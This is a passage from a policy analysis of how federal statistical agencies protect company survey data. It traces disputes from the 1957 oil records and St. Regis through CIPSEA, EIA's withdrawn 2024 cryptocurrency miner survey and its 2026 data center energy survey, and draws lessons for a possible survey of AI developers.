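The two readings came into conflict over oil records. After Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, oil supplies to Western Europe fell, and in early 1957 American gasoline prices rose sharply. The Justice Department was already investigating the major oil companies, and in February Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Interior Department for all of its petroleum files, including those of the Bureau of Mines, which then collected oil statistics.

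The Bureau of Mines relied on voluntary answers. Its form had a box that a company could tick to refuse disclosure, and the Bureau promised to keep those answers confidential except from defense agencies. The Bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, warned that companies would stop answering if the promise did not bind the Justice Department. Production was so concentrated that losing one large company's answers would make the figures worthless. The Interior Department supported him at first, then gave way in September 1957 and let Justice officials read the files. The next year Ankeny's superiors ordered him to give Justice access to the standard survey forms as well.

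The White House budget office, which oversaw federal statistics, concluded that it had no clear power to stop this. Peyton Stapp, one of its officials, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", because publicity would make companies distrust every federal survey. His caution makes the harm hard to judge, since companies could not react to a disclosure they had not heard about. The disclosure may also have achieved little. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in May 1958, but a judge acquitted them in February 1960, and Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the Bureau's data played a part in the trial.

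### St. Regis and the copies in the filing cabinet

The Census Bureau had a stronger confidentiality law than the Bureau of Mines and refused to show company returns to the FTC, so the FTC tried to get copies from the companies. Many companies had kept copies at the Census Bureau's suggestion. According to Edwin Goldfield, an assistant director at the time, the Bureau sent each company an extra blank form for this purpose, in case it had questions later or the company wanted to consult the copy for the next survey.

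One of them was the St. Regis Paper Company. In 1956 the FTC opened an inquiry into whether the company's purchases of other corporations broke the antitrust laws, and it ordered St. Regis to file special reports and documents. The company resisted for years, and in July 1959 the FTC declared it in default and began proceedings to fine it $100 a day. By April 1960 St. Regis had handed over everything except its copies of its census returns, which it went to court to protect.

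The census law barred the Bureau from using returns for anything but statistics, from publishing figures that identified a company, and from letting outsiders examine the returns. It did not mention copies that companies kept, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether its confidentiality rules covered them. One court protected Beatrice Foods' copies, while another ruled against St. Regis in December 1960.

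The U.S. Supreme Court heard *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) in November and ruled for the government the next month, by six votes to three. Justice Tom Clark, writing for the majority, held that Congress had limited what officials could do with returns "while in the hands of those persons receiving them", a group that did not include the company. Clark also thought that courts should read laws narrowly if those laws keep good evidence out of a case, and he pointed out that Congress had protected other kinds of reports explicitly when it wanted to.

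Justice Hugo Black dissented. The census form had promised that the government would not use the answers for taxation, investigation or regulation, and he thought this promise bound every part of the government.

Clark had the stronger argument about what the statute prohibited, because the text covered only the Bureau and its staff. Black considered what a company would reasonably have understood from the form. A company deciding how candidly to answer would care about Black's question, because it makes no difference to the company whether an FTC lawyer reads the Bureau's copy or the company's own.

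Clark's papers suggest that the justices did not give much weight to this. Seven of the eight pages of his memorandum to his colleagues were about the company's obstruction and the fines. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that the issue was "not so terribly important", because the FTC could find the same facts by other means and a company could destroy its copies. Within the government, the Commerce Department, which included the Census Bureau, filed a brief against the FTC's position, and the budget office also opposed it.

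The Bureau saw effects before the Court ruled. In June 1961 its director, Richard Scammon, wrote to the Justice Department that the Beatrice and St. Regis cases had caused widespread suspicion of the Bureau's promises. He said that some of the largest companies had not filed reports for a few basic series, and that companies were more reluctant to answer voluntary surveys. Scammon gave no numbers and was trying to stop another subpoena, so his letter is weaker evidence than a count of returns would be. He also explained that the Bureau wanted prompt figures, often before a company had audited its accounts, and would not get them if the company's lawyers had to review every return first.

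Within a year, Congress amended the census law to protect companies' retained copies. A House committee heard dozens of witnesses in July 1962, and trade associations, economists and statisticians supported the Bureau. The amendment barred any federal official outside the census program from requiring a company to produce its copies. It also made the copies "immune from legal process", and nobody could use them as evidence without the company's consent. President John Kennedy signed the amendment on October 15.

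### The antitrust division and EIA

The 1962 amendment protected only census returns. When Congress set up the energy data system in the 1970s, it did not give energy companies the same protection, and it expected other agencies to use the companies' data.

In 1979 eight oil companies challenged an order from EIA to file Form EIA-28, the annual financial report that Congress had required from major energy producers (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1979). EIA had sent the order to 27 companies. The challengers lost, and in March 1981 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, writing that the companies had to answer 7,200 separate requests covering almost every aspect of their finances, and that the Department of Energy released the answers on request to the antitrust offices of the Justice Department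 and the FTC (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1981).

By the end of the 1980s, EIA had come to see itself as a statistical agency. In December 1989 very cold weather hit the eastern United States, and heating fuel ran short and rose in price. Prices rose again after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Justice Department investigated whether oil companies had fixed prices and asked EIA for company-level data. EIA refused, arguing that it was a statistical agency and that the proprietary data it collected were confidential. The Justice Department closed its investigation without the data but later took up the legal question again.

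There were innocent explanations for the price increases, though they did not rule out price-fixing. GAO's *Federal Responses to December 1989 Heating Fuel Shortages Were Limited* (1991), testimony from the congressional audit office, attributed the shortage mainly to the cold and to a distribution system that could not move stocks fast enough. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that gasoline was still cheap by historical standards, at an average of $1.246 a gallon in August 1990 compared with $1.353 in 1981, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Justice Orders Data on US Gasoline Prices*. To test for price-fixing, investigators would want to know what each company produced, stored and charged, and EIA had much of that information.

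On March 20, 1991, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Energy Information Administration (EIA) had to share company-level data with the Justice Department. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 required EIA to share such data with agencies that requested it for "official use", which the office concluded might include law enforcement. EIA had no discretion to refuse, because the Act provides that the data "shall be disclosed" and makes no exception for statistical agencies.

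Hall Approved, a free legal archive, does not list the 1991 opinion among its 13 from that year, but the office explained its general approach to such requests in other opinions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intragovernmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) reviewed several of these opinions while advising a housing regulator. The office presumes that federal agencies may share information freely, because the President controls all of them. According to a 1985 opinion, Congress can restrict sharing only through legislation that "leaves no doubt" about its intent. The office also cited court decisions suggesting that the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority, applies only to public disclosure. Under this approach, a general promise of confidentiality would not have protected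 EIA's data even if the 1974 Act had said nothing about sharing.

The 1999 opinion is also relevant to surveys of very few companies. The Paperwork Reduction Act explicitly allows agencies to share data that they collect from ten or more persons. The housing regulator collected data from only two companies, the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the office decided that this clause did not apply, but it found implied authority to share the data in the regulator's own statute. If an agency questioned only nine AI developers to avoid paperwork clearance, that alone would not protect their answers from being shared with other agencies.

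Nobody seems to have measured how the 1991 opinion affected companies' willingness to report. Refiners were legally required to file, unlike companies in the Bureau of Mines' voluntary surveys, so response rates were unlikely to fall. But refiners could have rounded figures, interpreted questions in their own favor or sent every form to their lawyers, and EIA would have had trouble detecting any of it. The agency did have to tell respondents about its policy, and its website gave the 1991 decision as that policy until 2005.

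### How Congress came to pass CIPSEA

After 1991, a company's protection depended on which agency had sent the form. The Census Bureau could refuse to give a company's return to the antitrust division, and the company could refuse to hand over its own copy. EIA had to give the division the data it requested, even if the same company had reported nearly identical figures to the Census Bureau.

CIPSEA gave agencies outside the Census Bureau a general protection that they could offer to respondents. The title of the House bill, U.S. Congress' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002), gives two aims, to protect information that the public supplied for statistical purposes and to let designated statistical agencies exchange business data "for statistical purposes only". Statisticians had sought this kind of exchange in the 1930s to avoid surveying companies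 twice. The 1942 law tried to allow it but was unclear about who could receive the data, and prosecutors used the ambiguity. The 2002 law, enacted in December, removed the ambiguity by limiting sharing to statistical purposes and dropping the 1942 exception for agencies whose demands for information were backed by criminal penalties.

CIPSEA's connection to the 1991 dispute is visible in its text, which specifically overrides the energy statutes that had obliged EIA to share company-level data. Its connection to the earlier cases is looser, and Anderson and Seltzer think later officials had mostly forgotten them. In 1975 Joseph Duncan, who oversaw federal statistical policy, told a meeting of statisticians that he knew of no case in which federal statisticians had broken a confidentiality pledge. He evidently did not know about the oil returns of 1957 or the wartime disclosures. The officials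 who hid those cases to preserve trust also kept their successors from learning how weak the legal protections had been.

### What the repairs cover and what Congress could undo

CIPSEA has a gap like the one in St. Regis. It prohibits disclosure "by an agency" of data acquired under a pledge, and the 1962 amendment on retained copies applies only to census reports. Under Clark's reasoning, a court could hold that a company's own copy of another agency's form is open to subpoena, since the company is not the agency. Congress could prevent this for an AI survey by repeating the 1962 wording in the law creating the survey. Otherwise, the agency could let companies file through a website that leaves them no copy, though this would make mistakes harder for them to correct.

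Neither law protects the underlying facts. An antitrust lawyer who cannot obtain a company's census return can still demand its sales ledger. Similarly, a CIPSEA pledge on a survey of training runs would protect the developer's answers but not its computing logs or its contracts with cloud providers.

Both protections are ordinary statutes, so a later Congress could repeal them or add exceptions with a simple majority in each house and the President's signature, subject to the Senate's rules on debate. A single section of the 1942 Act, a long war bill, suspended the confidentiality of everything the Commerce Department held, including answers already on file. A company could therefore hand over its data under a promise of confidentiality that Congress overrides in a crisis ten years later.

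Congress weakened confidentiality again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the Patriot Act loosened the protection of personal data held by the National Center for Education Statistics. Congress re-enacted that change in 2002, the same year it passed CIPSEA. Security was the justification in both 1942 and 2001, and a government might use it again if it came to regard large AI training runs as a security matter.

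An agency can limit what prosecutors and police could obtain by keeping less data. In the nineteenth century, statisticians in the Australian colony of Victoria were willing to destroy individual returns to protect them. An AI agency could delete company-level data once it had checked and published its totals, which would leave little to disclose if a later law required it. But the agency could then no longer correct old figures or study how individual companies changed, a large loss for a new survey whose first definitions will probably be wrong.

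An administration might also weaken the pledge without asking Congress. Anderson and Seltzer doubt that officials could withstand sustained pressure from someone like a powerful attorney general, because the office that oversees federal statistics ranks fairly low within OMB. They note that OMB took more than four years to issue guidance on CIPSEA. In the cases they studied, Congress tended to support confidentiality once a dispute became public, while the courts and senior executive officials often did not. If that pattern holds, an agency under pressure has more to gain from publicity than Stapp believed in 1958. CIPSEA's criminal penalties also give agency staff a personal reason to refuse improper requests, which the promise on the Bureau of Mines' form did not.

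### The case for giving investigators access

Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, made the fullest argument against confidentiality at the 1962 hearings. He thought the Supreme Court's decision in St. Regis did not go far enough, and argued that the Justice Department and the FTC should generally be able to see any evidence of antitrust violations held by the Census Bureau. He also wanted Congress to end the secrecy of the Bureau's own files. Celler compared the arrangement to a game of "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government". He considered the secrecy a threat to the free market it was supposed to serve, because competition depended on enforcing the antitrust laws.

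The FTC had made a more practical complaint in 1953. It had legal authority to obtain the same information from companies, so the Bureau's refusal either made the FTC collect the data again, which meant companies had to answer twice, or left it without information it needed for its duties.

Statisticians replied that regulators should use their own powers. Goldfield recalled telling FTC officials that they could copy a blank census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it to any company they liked. The officials said this would not be satisfactory, because a company would have answered the Census Bureau honestly under a guarantee of secrecy, whereas answering the same questions for the FTC would be like testifying against itself. They wanted to show a court what the company had "honestly reported against itself".

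In their answer, the prosecutors concede much of the statisticians' case. Census returns were good evidence because companies trusted the promise of confidentiality, and companies would have stopped trusting it once the returns appeared in court. After a few cases, both the statistics and the evidence would have become less reliable. This argument for confidentiality is weaker where companies already expect other agencies to see their returns, as refiners do.

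In the late 1940s the Census Bureau let a military procurement board see the returns of companies that signed waivers, and CIPSEA also allows disclosure with consent. Asking for consent works when an agency wants data for planning, but it does not settle the disagreement over access for prosecutors and police, because a company under investigation has little reason to agree.

Secrecy hinders investigators most when they do not know whom to suspect. A price-fixing agreement may be visible only in a comparison of several companies' figures, and a statistical agency may be the only body that has them all. Without those figures, prosecutors may have no reason to issue a subpoena. Enforcers therefore have an interest in data even when no particular case requires it. When EIA proposed in 2001 to keep more information about individual fossil-fueled power plants confidential, including fuel costs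 and retail revenue, staff at the FTC (2001) filed comments.

An AI agency could face the problem in a more serious form. If its staff noticed that a developer's reported compute implied a larger training run than the developer had disclosed to a safety regulator, a CIPSEA pledge would bar them from telling the regulator. They could refer the developer for prosecution only if it had lied to them, and its statistical answers might be accurate. The regulator would need its own power to demand records and an independent reason to use it, such as electricity data or a report from a chip supplier. If Congress gave developers the pledge without giving any regulator that power, secrecy would protect the violation, as Celler feared.

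## The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA has used its 1974 powers on a new computing industry once. In early 2024 it ordered 82 companies that mine Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies to report every month on their sites, machines and electricity use. Less than six weeks after asking OMB to approve the survey, EIA withdrew it and agreed to destroy the answers.

Bitcoin is a cryptocurrency, a digital currency that runs without a central bank. Miners maintain its record of transactions, the blockchain, by competing to solve a numerical puzzle. Their computers make trillions of guesses a second, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and earns new coins. This method, called proof of work, uses so much electricity that power is a mining company's main operating cost. Like AI developers, the larger miners run data centers full of specialized chips.

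### What EIA could not measure

EIA collects data on electricity sales to broad groups such as homes, shops and factories, so its surveys did not show which customers were miners. It had already tried to learn about data centers through its survey of commercial buildings. According to EIA's *Supporting Statement* for the mining survey, asking the facilities to provide data voluntarily was ineffective. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that welcomed the mandatory survey, said many others had tried and failed to gather the information.

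EIA therefore had to estimate. In EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), it put mining's share of US electricity use between 0.6 and 2.3 percent. It started from a University of Cambridge estimate that Bitcoin mining used 67 to 240 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) worldwide in 2023, and assumed that about 38 percent of the activity was in the United States:

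67 TWh × 0.38 ≈ 25 TWh, and 240 TWh × 0.38 ≈ 91 TWh, out of national demand of 3,900 TWh

The 38 percent figure was two years old. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites a 2024 survey, covering about 48 percent of the Bitcoin network's computing power, in which the United States accounted for 75.4 percent of reported power consumption. American companies may have been more likely to answer that survey, but if the true share was close to 75.4 percent, EIA's range was too low.

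EIA also searched company reports, trade publications and news articles and found 137 mining facilities. It found the maximum power demand of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts. Based on information from a few facilities, EIA assumed that the 101 ran at 80 percent of this maximum and estimated that they used about 70 TWh of electricity a year.

A mandatory survey would have replaced these assumptions with reported consumption, but only for the companies EIA had found. EIA did not know how much of the industry its list covered, so in Part B of its *Supporting Statement* it ruled out using the answers to estimate a national total. The 25 largest companies held about 95 percent of the mining capacity EIA had identified.

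### The emergency request

On January 24, 2024, Joseph DeCarolis, then EIA's Administrator, asked OMB for emergency clearance. The Paperwork Reduction Act allows this if the information is essential to the agency's mission and the agency needs it before ordinary clearance could finish. The agency must also show one of the following:

- Ordinary clearance is reasonably likely to result in public harm.
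- An unanticipated event has occurred.
- Ordinary clearance is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the survey, or to make the agency miss a legal deadline.

DeCarolis based his request, EIA's *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), on the risk of public harm. He wrote that the price of Bitcoin had risen about 50 percent in three months, which encouraged more mining, while a cold snap had raised electricity demand in the central United States. Together these could cause demand peaks that disrupted the grid and raised prices, as in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. DeCarolis conceded that EIA could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm", but said it felt "a sense of urgency".

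The schedule undercut this argument. EIA planned to collect answers from February to July and publish them in the second half of 2024, long after the cold snap. It cited its emergency fuel surveys as precedents, including those after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Those emergencies had already begun, and officials used the data while they lasted. EIA also weakened its case in its own analysis of February 1, where it said that power markets had adjusted to mining after some early price spikes and that miners regularly cut their use when demand peaked.

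The survey's supporters had a better argument for urgency. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the data would help prevent outages and price spikes during extreme weather the following winter.

OMB approved the request in two days without changes. EIA had consulted the Environmental Protection Agency, the Treasury and other parts of the Department of Energy, but had not published a notice. As far as the miners knew, it had not contacted any of the companies it was about to survey.

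### What the companies had to report

EIA mailed a 26-page form to the 82 companies, which ran about 150 facilities. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association for the state's cryptocurrency industry, said in its *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) that its members began receiving the form around February 9. The first answers were due on February 23.

For each facility, a company had to report:

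- how much electricity it used, and what share went to mining
- its electricity provider and energy suppliers
- the number, age and electrical load of its mining machines
- its hash rate, the number of guesses its machines made each second

A company that did not respond faced a civil penalty of up to $12,937 a day for each violation. As with EIA's other mandatory surveys, it could also face court orders and criminal fines.

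EIA promised very little confidentiality. It protected only the names of each company's contacts and any electricity bills the company chose to send. Everything else was "public information" that EIA could release with the company's name attached. EIA intended to publish mostly totals, but it reserved the option to release a single facility's location and consumption where mining was highly concentrated. Other agencies could obtain the answers for regulation or law enforcement. They can obtain refiners' answers for the same purposes, but EIA keeps most of those from the public. The miners objected that a competitor could use the machine data to reverse-engineer their operations.

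EIA estimated that each company would need half an hour a month to answer, or 246 hours for all 82 companies over six months. Only EIA's own survey specialists had reviewed the form.

### The lawsuit and the court's order

On February 22, the day before the first deadline, the Texas Blockchain Council and one of its members, Riot Platforms, sued the Department of Energy, EIA and OMB in federal court in Waco, Texas. Riot is a publicly traded company with a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

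The plaintiffs argued that EIA had only speculated about public harm and had ignored OMB's emergency regulation, which requires an agency to take all practicable steps to consult the public and to publish a notice unless OMB waives the notice. OMB had also erred by approving the survey until July 31, 189 days after it received the request. The Act allows at most 180 days, and OMB's regulation only 90. The plaintiffs said that for all these reasons the approval also violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions.

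The 1974 Act lets EIA demand data about energy consumption. The plaintiffs argued that some of the proprietary information EIA wanted went beyond that, and this was their one objection that better procedure would not have fixed.

EIA responded by promising not to enforce the survey before March 25 and not to share any answers it received before then. Judge Alan Albright (Rowe 2024) was not satisfied, because the promise did not bind OMB or the rest of the Department of Energy. On February 23 he issued a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant when a plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

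Albright gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). Under appeals court precedent, unrecoverable money spent complying with an invalid demand usually counts as irreparable harm. The government argued that the half hour of work EIA estimated would cost almost nothing, but Riot had sworn that it had already spent more than 40 hours. After reading the form, Albright called EIA's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

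Riot had an incentive to report a high figure, and a company's first survey response takes longer than later ones. But even if Riot had overstated its time tenfold, the actual time of four hours would still be eight times EIA's estimate. EIA's low estimate had helped justify the survey to OMB, but it damaged the government's credibility in court.

Albright wrote that the government's facts about the emergency "fall far short of justifying such an action". He considered this enough to show that the plaintiffs would probably win, so he did not discuss the missing notice, the 189 days or the limits of the 1974 Act. His order barred the government from collecting the data for 14 days and from sharing any answers it already had. He ruled one day after the plaintiffs filed their complaint, before the two sides had fully argued the case in writing, so the order shows a judge's first view of the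 emergency claim and did not settle the law.

### The settlement

EIA withdrew the survey three days later. *Supplemental Declaration by Joseph DeCarolis* (DeCarolis, 2024) includes his letter to OMB, in which he explained that because of the litigation EIA could not collect any data before the end of the winter, and that it would use ordinary clearance for any similar survey. OMB approved the withdrawal the same day (Mancini, 2024, *Supplemental Declaration of Dominic J. Mancini*).

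The parties filed their settlement, Texas Blockchain Council's *Notice of Agreement* (2024), on March 1. EIA agreed to destroy all the answers it received, including any that arrived later, and to keep them confidential until then. It would publish a new notice, take comments for 60 days and follow the ordinary procedure if it decided to go ahead. The government paid $2,199.45 for the plaintiffs' legal costs. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, and the plaintiffs kept the right to challenge any future survey.

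DeCarolis had told OMB that the emergency survey would show EIA how to design the permanent one. When the answers were destroyed, EIA lost a few weeks of data and could no longer use them to find out which questions had confused companies or how complete its list was.

EIA had started ordinary clearance before the lawsuit. On February 9, EIA (2024) proposed extending the survey for three years "without change" and invited comments until April 9. Companies could comment on the form only after EIA had ordered them to fill it in. In March, EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension; Withdrawal* (2024) cancelled the proposal without offering a replacement.

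### Was the survey a political attack?

The miners also complained more broadly that the Biden administration was using EIA against an industry it disliked. In their lawsuit they called the emergency "a contrived political one". Representative Tom Emmer, a senior House Republican, told OMB that miners "do not present a threat to public safety", according to Blockworks' *Emmer says emergency bitcoin miner survey order was an abuse of power*.

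EIA faced considerable political pressure to survey miners. It told OMB that the White House science office and a group of senators led by Elizabeth Warren had recommended collecting the data. In 2022 the White House had suggested that executive action or legislation might limit or eliminate the most energy-intensive forms of mining. At a hearing in April 2023, Warren pressed Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm for a date, and Granholm said she hoped to have a mandatory survey "sometime in 2024". EIA compiled part of its list of facilities from letters that mining companies had sent to members of Congress who were investigating them.

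However, surveys often begin with a request from politicians, as EIA's survey of manufacturers did. EIA also had a technical reason to single out proof of work, because Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency that had stopped using it, used 0.005 percent as much power as Bitcoin. EIA's estimates would have been just as poor if Warren had never asked about mining. The plaintiffs alleged that outside pressure had driven the request, but not that anyone outside EIA had written the questions or would control the results. Albright did not rule on the motive.

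The 2023 hearing hurt EIA's case mainly because it showed that the department had been planning a mandatory survey at least nine months before EIA declared an emergency, long enough for ordinary clearance. Granholm had said that EIA would first wait for a report due at the end of 2023, which explains the delay but does not make the need for data unexpected.

The miners' fear of hostile use was reasonable, though, because under the form's confidentiality terms, an administration that had talked about restricting mining could have obtained each company's answers and used them to do so. A CIPSEA pledge would have removed that risk, which more time for comment would not have done, but EIA then could not have published the facility-level figures that local grid planners might have wanted.

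The industry did not oppose all compulsory reporting. In 2023 Texas passed a law, with the Texas Blockchain Council's support, requiring miners with more than 75 megawatts of capacity to register with the state's grid operator and share data with it. Texas had courted the miners, and they evidently trusted the state more than the federal government.

### After the settlement

EIA tried again in July 2024 with a public listening session. Stephen Harvey, an adviser to the Administrator, said that EIA usually just renewed existing surveys, which was not very controversial, but that this one might be different, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*. EIA planned to publish a proposal that quarter.

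Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported the industry's reaction. Tom Mapes of the Digital Energy Council said miners worried EIA's data might be "weaponized". Margot Paez, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a fellow of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, wanted a university to run the survey instead. Lee Bratcher, who led the Texas Blockchain Council, said miners would be open to sharing information, but that EIA should have surveyed all data centers and identified those that can cut their power use quickly.

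According to the Congressional Research Service, EIA had not tried again to survey the miners by April 2026. The Department of Energy estimated that miners used 25 to 100 TWh of electricity in 2024, a wider range than the one EIA had wanted to narrow. When EIA turned to data centers in 2026, it began with voluntary pilot studies.

### What a first survey needs to survive a challenge

The emergency route would not have saved much time even if it had worked. If EIA had published its first notice on January 31, when it announced the survey, ordinary clearance, which takes six to nine months, would have ended between late July and late October. Companies could have started reporting before the winter that concerned the Sierra Club. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kara Rollins, told Fortune (2024) that an ordinary survey could take a year or longer. A one-year process would still have produced data by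 early 2025.

EIA could also have tested the form on fewer than ten miners before seeking clearance. The tests would have shown that the form took far longer than half an hour and given EIA evidence that it had consulted the industry.

Ordinary clearance would not have settled whether the 1974 Act covers questions about machines. The plaintiffs accepted that EIA could ask about energy consumption, and an AI company would probably have to report its data centers' electricity use under the same Act. But the compute used in a training run, or the date of the next one, is much harder to describe as energy data. A government that wanted those facts would face less legal risk if a new statute explicitly covered them, but passing one could take longer than ordinary clearance.

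Emergency clearance may still be defensible when an unexpected event has already happened, the agency can publish the data in time to help, and it had not spent months planning the survey. Even then, the approval lasts at most six months, which is too short for a regular data series. An AI agency might use it after a serious accident or a sudden halt in chip supplies. The steady growth of computing clusters would be a weak justification because officials have watched it for years, as they had watched Bitcoin mining.

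## The US survey of data center energy use

After withdrawing the mining survey, EIA set out to measure energy use at all kinds of data centers, and this time it moved more slowly. It tested its questions on volunteers in the spring of 2026, in April promised two senators a mandatory survey, and proposed a national form on November 27.

Until then officials had only estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) puts data centers' electricity use in 2023 at about 176 TWh, or 4.4 percent of US consumption. The figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, and leaves out cryptocurrency. The laboratory projects that data centers will use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, according to *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The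 gap between those figures is more than 5 percent of the country's electricity, and utilities have to decide how much of it to build for.

EIA already knew that a voluntary survey would not be enough. In an earlier pilot study, reported in 2021, it surveyed 50 data centers and received 9 responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nine sites are too few to represent the industry, particularly if the ones that responded had the least to hide.

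### The voluntary pilots

EIA Administrator Tristan Abbey announced the new pilots at an energy conference in Houston. He called them "a data exploration exercise" and said the agency would gather findings piecemeal before launching a "mainstay-type survey", according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. The pilots began on March 25, 2026. EIA sent a web questionnaire to companies in Texas and Washington state and interviewed companies in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, in person.

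EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centers in the three regions and asked each to report on at least one site there. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling systems and "server metrics". A company with several sites could presumably choose which one to report on, so the survey could test the questions but not measure the total electricity use of a region's data centers.

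The pilots were voluntary because EIA ran them under a generic clearance, a standing approval from OMB that covers a series of small tests without requiring the agency to publish two notices for each one. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that this clearance requires responses to be voluntary. It let EIA test its form on far more than nine companies without making an emergency request or waiting months. EIA had not run such a test with the miners.

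EIA planned a second round in three other states and expected to finish both rounds by late September, then start on the mandatory form, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, which relays reporting by Wired. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), from the trade publication Voltgrid News, had found no published results as of the end of November. Companies commenting on the national form therefore could not tell how many of the 196 had answered or which questions they had left blank.

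### The senators' letter and EIA's reply

On the day the pilots began, Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to EIA asking it to make annual reporting mandatory. They based the request on the 1974 Act and wanted the data made public. The letter, published by Warren's office, lists hourly, annual and peak electricity use among the data to collect, along with the prices data centers pay.

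The senators wanted the figures partly to check whether companies were keeping the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They argued that officials could not tell without comprehensive reports. Seven technology companies had signed the pledge on March 4, agreeing to supply or buy the new electricity generation they need and to pay for upgrades to power lines. By late November the White House listed 327 signatories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026).

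EIA replied on April 9 that it was working toward a mandatory survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) presents this as a success. The senators' letter probably deserves less credit than that, because Abbey had described the pilots as steps toward a regular survey before EIA could have received it. But EIA had now made a written commitment to senators from both parties that the survey would be mandatory. Data center companies would find it harder to portray the survey as a Democratic project, as the miners had done with the 2024 survey, because a Republican senator had requested it and a Trump appointee had designed it.

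The senators and the agency nevertheless wanted different things. To check whether a company has kept its pledge, an official has to use that company's figures to judge it, which CIPSEA classes as a nonstatistical purpose. EIA could collect everything on the senators' list under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge and still be unable to tell them whether any of the seven companies had kept its pledge.

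### Form EIA-872

In the November notice EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. This is the power that the computing equipment is designed to draw, before cooling. Voltgrid News gives EIA's estimates as follows:

- 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year
- 12,200 hours of work in total, or about 8.7 hours each
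- a total cost of $1,158,268, or a little over $800 each

EIA had told OMB that cryptocurrency miners would need half an hour a month to complete its survey, a figure that the judge in Texas found close to misleading. It estimates that data centers will need more than four times as many hours as manufacturers will need for their new annual form. A high estimate makes a survey look more burdensome to OMB, but it is much easier to defend if a company sues.

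The notice defines a facility as a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that is dedicated to servers, storage and network equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal. Without the campus rule, a company could divide a large site into buildings and report each as a small data center.

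According to Voltgrid News, EIA did not state in the notice whether companies would have to answer, and it did not list the questions. EIA has not necessarily dropped its April promise. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to tell respondents on the form or in its instructions whether answering is mandatory, and EIA's catalogue of surveys gives this for each form, along with the legal authority. But companies need to know now, because they have different reasons to comment on a voluntary survey than on one that carries fines. If EIA waits until the second notice to announce that answering is mandatory, they will have 30 days to respond instead of 60.

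The first comment period ends on January 26, 2027. On the usual schedule of six to nine months, OMB would approve the form between late May and late August. EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so the first results would describe 2026 and would be unlikely to appear before late 2027. Because the industry is adding capacity quickly, they would already be out of date as a measure of current demand. EIA describes the survey as part of a general move from surveys every few years to annual ones.

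The most important change from 2024 is that EIA would publish only aggregates and protect the answers under CIPSEA, which it had not offered the miners. This does not resolve the miners' other objection, that the 1974 Act may not cover questions about machines. EIA has said the new form would cover energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Cooling systems plainly fit that description. The number and type of AI chips might fit too, since chips use most of the power, but a company challenging the survey would probably start with the questions about chips.

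### The utilities' reports

Congress meanwhile passed a bill that would require EIA to collect some of the same information from electricity suppliers. The bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, is mainly about speeding up permits for power lines, pipelines and other projects. The Senate passed it on November 19 by 62 votes to 33, as an amendment to another bill, according to IBTimes UK's *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator*. Congress completed passage on December 1, leaving the bill for the President to sign. The administration supported it.

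商傳媒 reported that the Act requires EIA to expand Form EIA-861, the annual report in which utilities give their sales to homes, businesses and factories, to cover computing sites. Utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the bill, cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

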